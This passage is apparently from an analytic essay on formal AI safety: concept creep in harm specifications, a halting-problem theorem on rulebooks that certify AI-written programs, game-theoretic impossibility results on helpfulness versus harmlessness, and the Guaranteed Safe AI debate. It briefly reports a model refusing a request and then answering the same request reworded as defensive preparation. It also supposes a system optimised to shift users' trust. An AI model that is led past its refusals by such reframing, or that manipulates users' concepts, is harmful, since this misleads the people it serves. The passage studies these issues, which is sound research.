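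This conclusion does concern adequacy, but its premises don't all apply equally well to a definition of harm. People's verdicts on cases show how they use a word, so they are the right evidence for whether a definition matches that use. The gap between facts and values matters instead for whether a system ought to avoid everything people call harm. Plural values are a smaller problem for a specification than for a utility function, because a specification only divides behaviour into allowed and forbidden. It can forbid liver damage without ranking liberty against equality, but deciding whether to allow a truthful answer that distresses a dying patient is harder.

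The premise about changing concepts is the most serious for a safety proof. A proof needs a fixed formula, so any specification used in a proof is closed, at least until it is next revised. Fearnley and Habli's examples of concept creep showed how a change in usage can make a specification too permissive. In the consent example, the system itself causes the change, and if trusting users are easier to satisfy, optimisation pushes the system towards causing it. A search in a model whose users never change would not find this behaviour.

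### A theorem about rulebooks

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) contains the strongest mathematical result here, though it concerns a different question. It considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. It assumes that the programs can perform any computation with no limit on time or memory, that the rules are fixed in advance, and that a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time.

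A rule might forbid programs from ever performing a certain operation. A program could simulate some other computation and perform the operation only if that computation stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If the gatekeeper had checkable evidence for every safe program, she could confirm that a computation never stops whenever that is true. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can do this.

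Pérez-Acle also gives a more concrete case, a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

Violations of this rule are easier to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run an unsafe program until it breaks the rule. Two other rules require that published output not depend on a secret and that every request eventually get an answer. For either rule, no checkable rulebook can cover all the compliant programs or all the violations. A time limit makes every question decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for nearly the whole limit on at least one program.

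The theorem is about decidability, not about whether the rule captures what people mean by "safe". "Never perform this operation" is an exact rule, and Pérez-Acle notes that all three rules have short exact descriptions in ordinary arithmetic. The theorem would hold even if the rule matched that meaning perfectly, and also if the rule had nothing to do with safety.

The difficulty also has limited practical effect. A sound rulebook rejects some programs that are safe under the rule but never approves an unsafe one, and a developer can restrict herself to programs that she can prove safe. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from specially built programs and is not typical.

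### When helping a defender also helps an attacker

An impossibility theorem about harm also needs a definition of harm, so anyone who cites the theorem has to ask whether the definition is adequate. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a familiar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked it for ways to make a coworker unhappy. When they wrote instead that they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it described likely tactics, which someone planning to upset a coworker could also use.

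They model the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. The AI system gives advice that both can read. They prove that three conditions cannot hold together:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy, the one that guarantees her the most whatever the attacker does.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still lacks the information to compute his best strategy.
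- No situational awareness: the advice is public and cannot depend on who is asking.

The proof works because the hard part of solving a large game is finding out which options the best strategies use. In almost all games, the attacker can work this out from the defender's best strategy, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve.

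The theorem measures harmfulness by the attacker's ability to compute his best strategy, which differs from harm in the ordinary sense. Suppose a watchman guards either the front door or the back door, and a burglar tries one of them. The watchman scores 3 if both are at the front, 1 if both are at the back and 0 otherwise. His best strategy is to guard the front a quarter of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.75. If he guards each door half the time and the burglar always goes to the back, the watchman averages only 0.5.

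Public advice that leads both to play their best strategies raises the watchman's average to 0.75. It counts towards harmfulness because the burglar can compute his best strategy from it, yet it leaves the watchman better off and the burglar worse off than before. (Nobody needs an adviser for a game this small, but the same can happen in a large one.)

The measure also has no default to compare with. Mattsson and colleagues note that if attackers could already solve all these games unaided, non-maximal harmfulness would fail even with no advice. An AI system that said nothing would then be maximally harmful by this definition.

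Mattsson and colleagues get a different result from another model, which also measures help by the change in a player's average payoff. In its games, only the AI system knows the state of the world. One game has four equally likely states. In states A and B, the defender's choice alone decides whether she gets 1 or 0, and in C and D the attacker's choice alone decides it. Each player averages 1/2 whether the system reveals nothing or everything. If it publicly announces A or B when one of them occurs, but does not say which of C and D has occurred, the defender always gets 1 in A and B and averages 1/2 in C and D. Her overall average rises to 3/4 and the attacker's falls to 1/4, so public advice can help a defender without helping an attacker.

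This does not refute the theorem, which is about players who lack computing power, not information, but it does show that "helpfulness and harmlessness conflict" is too broad a summary. Mattsson and colleagues say they chose games of pure conflict because helpfulness and harmfulness have precise definitions there, not because most real interactions are like that. They also discuss why the model may not fit the problem. When the players' interests only partly conflict, advice that reaches only the defender can hurt her. In one of their examples, her payoff falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects her to get advice and changes his choice.

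### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

None of these results rules out Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues in which a verifier checks a system against a world model and a safety specification. Its critics object, more practically, that the hard part is specifying harm. They ask, for example, how anyone would specify that a system must not exploit its users' psychology. They also complain that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI to show that it is important.

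Defenders largely accept this for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. They propose using the framework instead for tasks such as running electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can say which states a system must never enter. This makes the specification much easier to write, but engineers still need to search for harmful behaviour that it allows. For example, a grid controller required to minimise costs while keeping the frequency within fixed limits might cut off a hospital whenever demand is high.

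They also propose conservative bounds, which forbid more than necessary so as not to miss anything harmful. To stop a DNA synthesis machine from making dangerous viruses, a checker could reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which defenders consider acceptable. Like the necessary condition for harm to the pharmacy's customers, such a bound is safe only if it covers every harmful case. This one would miss a virus that destroys wheat, because such a virus doesn't need to enter human cells.

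The remaining reply is human review. A biosafety board could approve a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. Because a specification is written down, many people can inspect it, and AI tools can look for surprising consequences to show them. This is an advantage over values hidden in a neural network's weights. But a list of approved sequences relies on the board's judgement about each one, so the formal part establishes only that the machine follows the list.

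The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much useful and dangerous work lies in domains that don't require a general formalisation of harm, and less about whether such a formalisation is possible. A trial could supply some evidence if one team published a specification for a grid controller and outsiders searched for behaviour that it allows but the grid's engineers and customers reject. If outsiders kept finding such behaviour after many revisions to the specification, the critics' objection would apply even to the domains that defenders have chosen.
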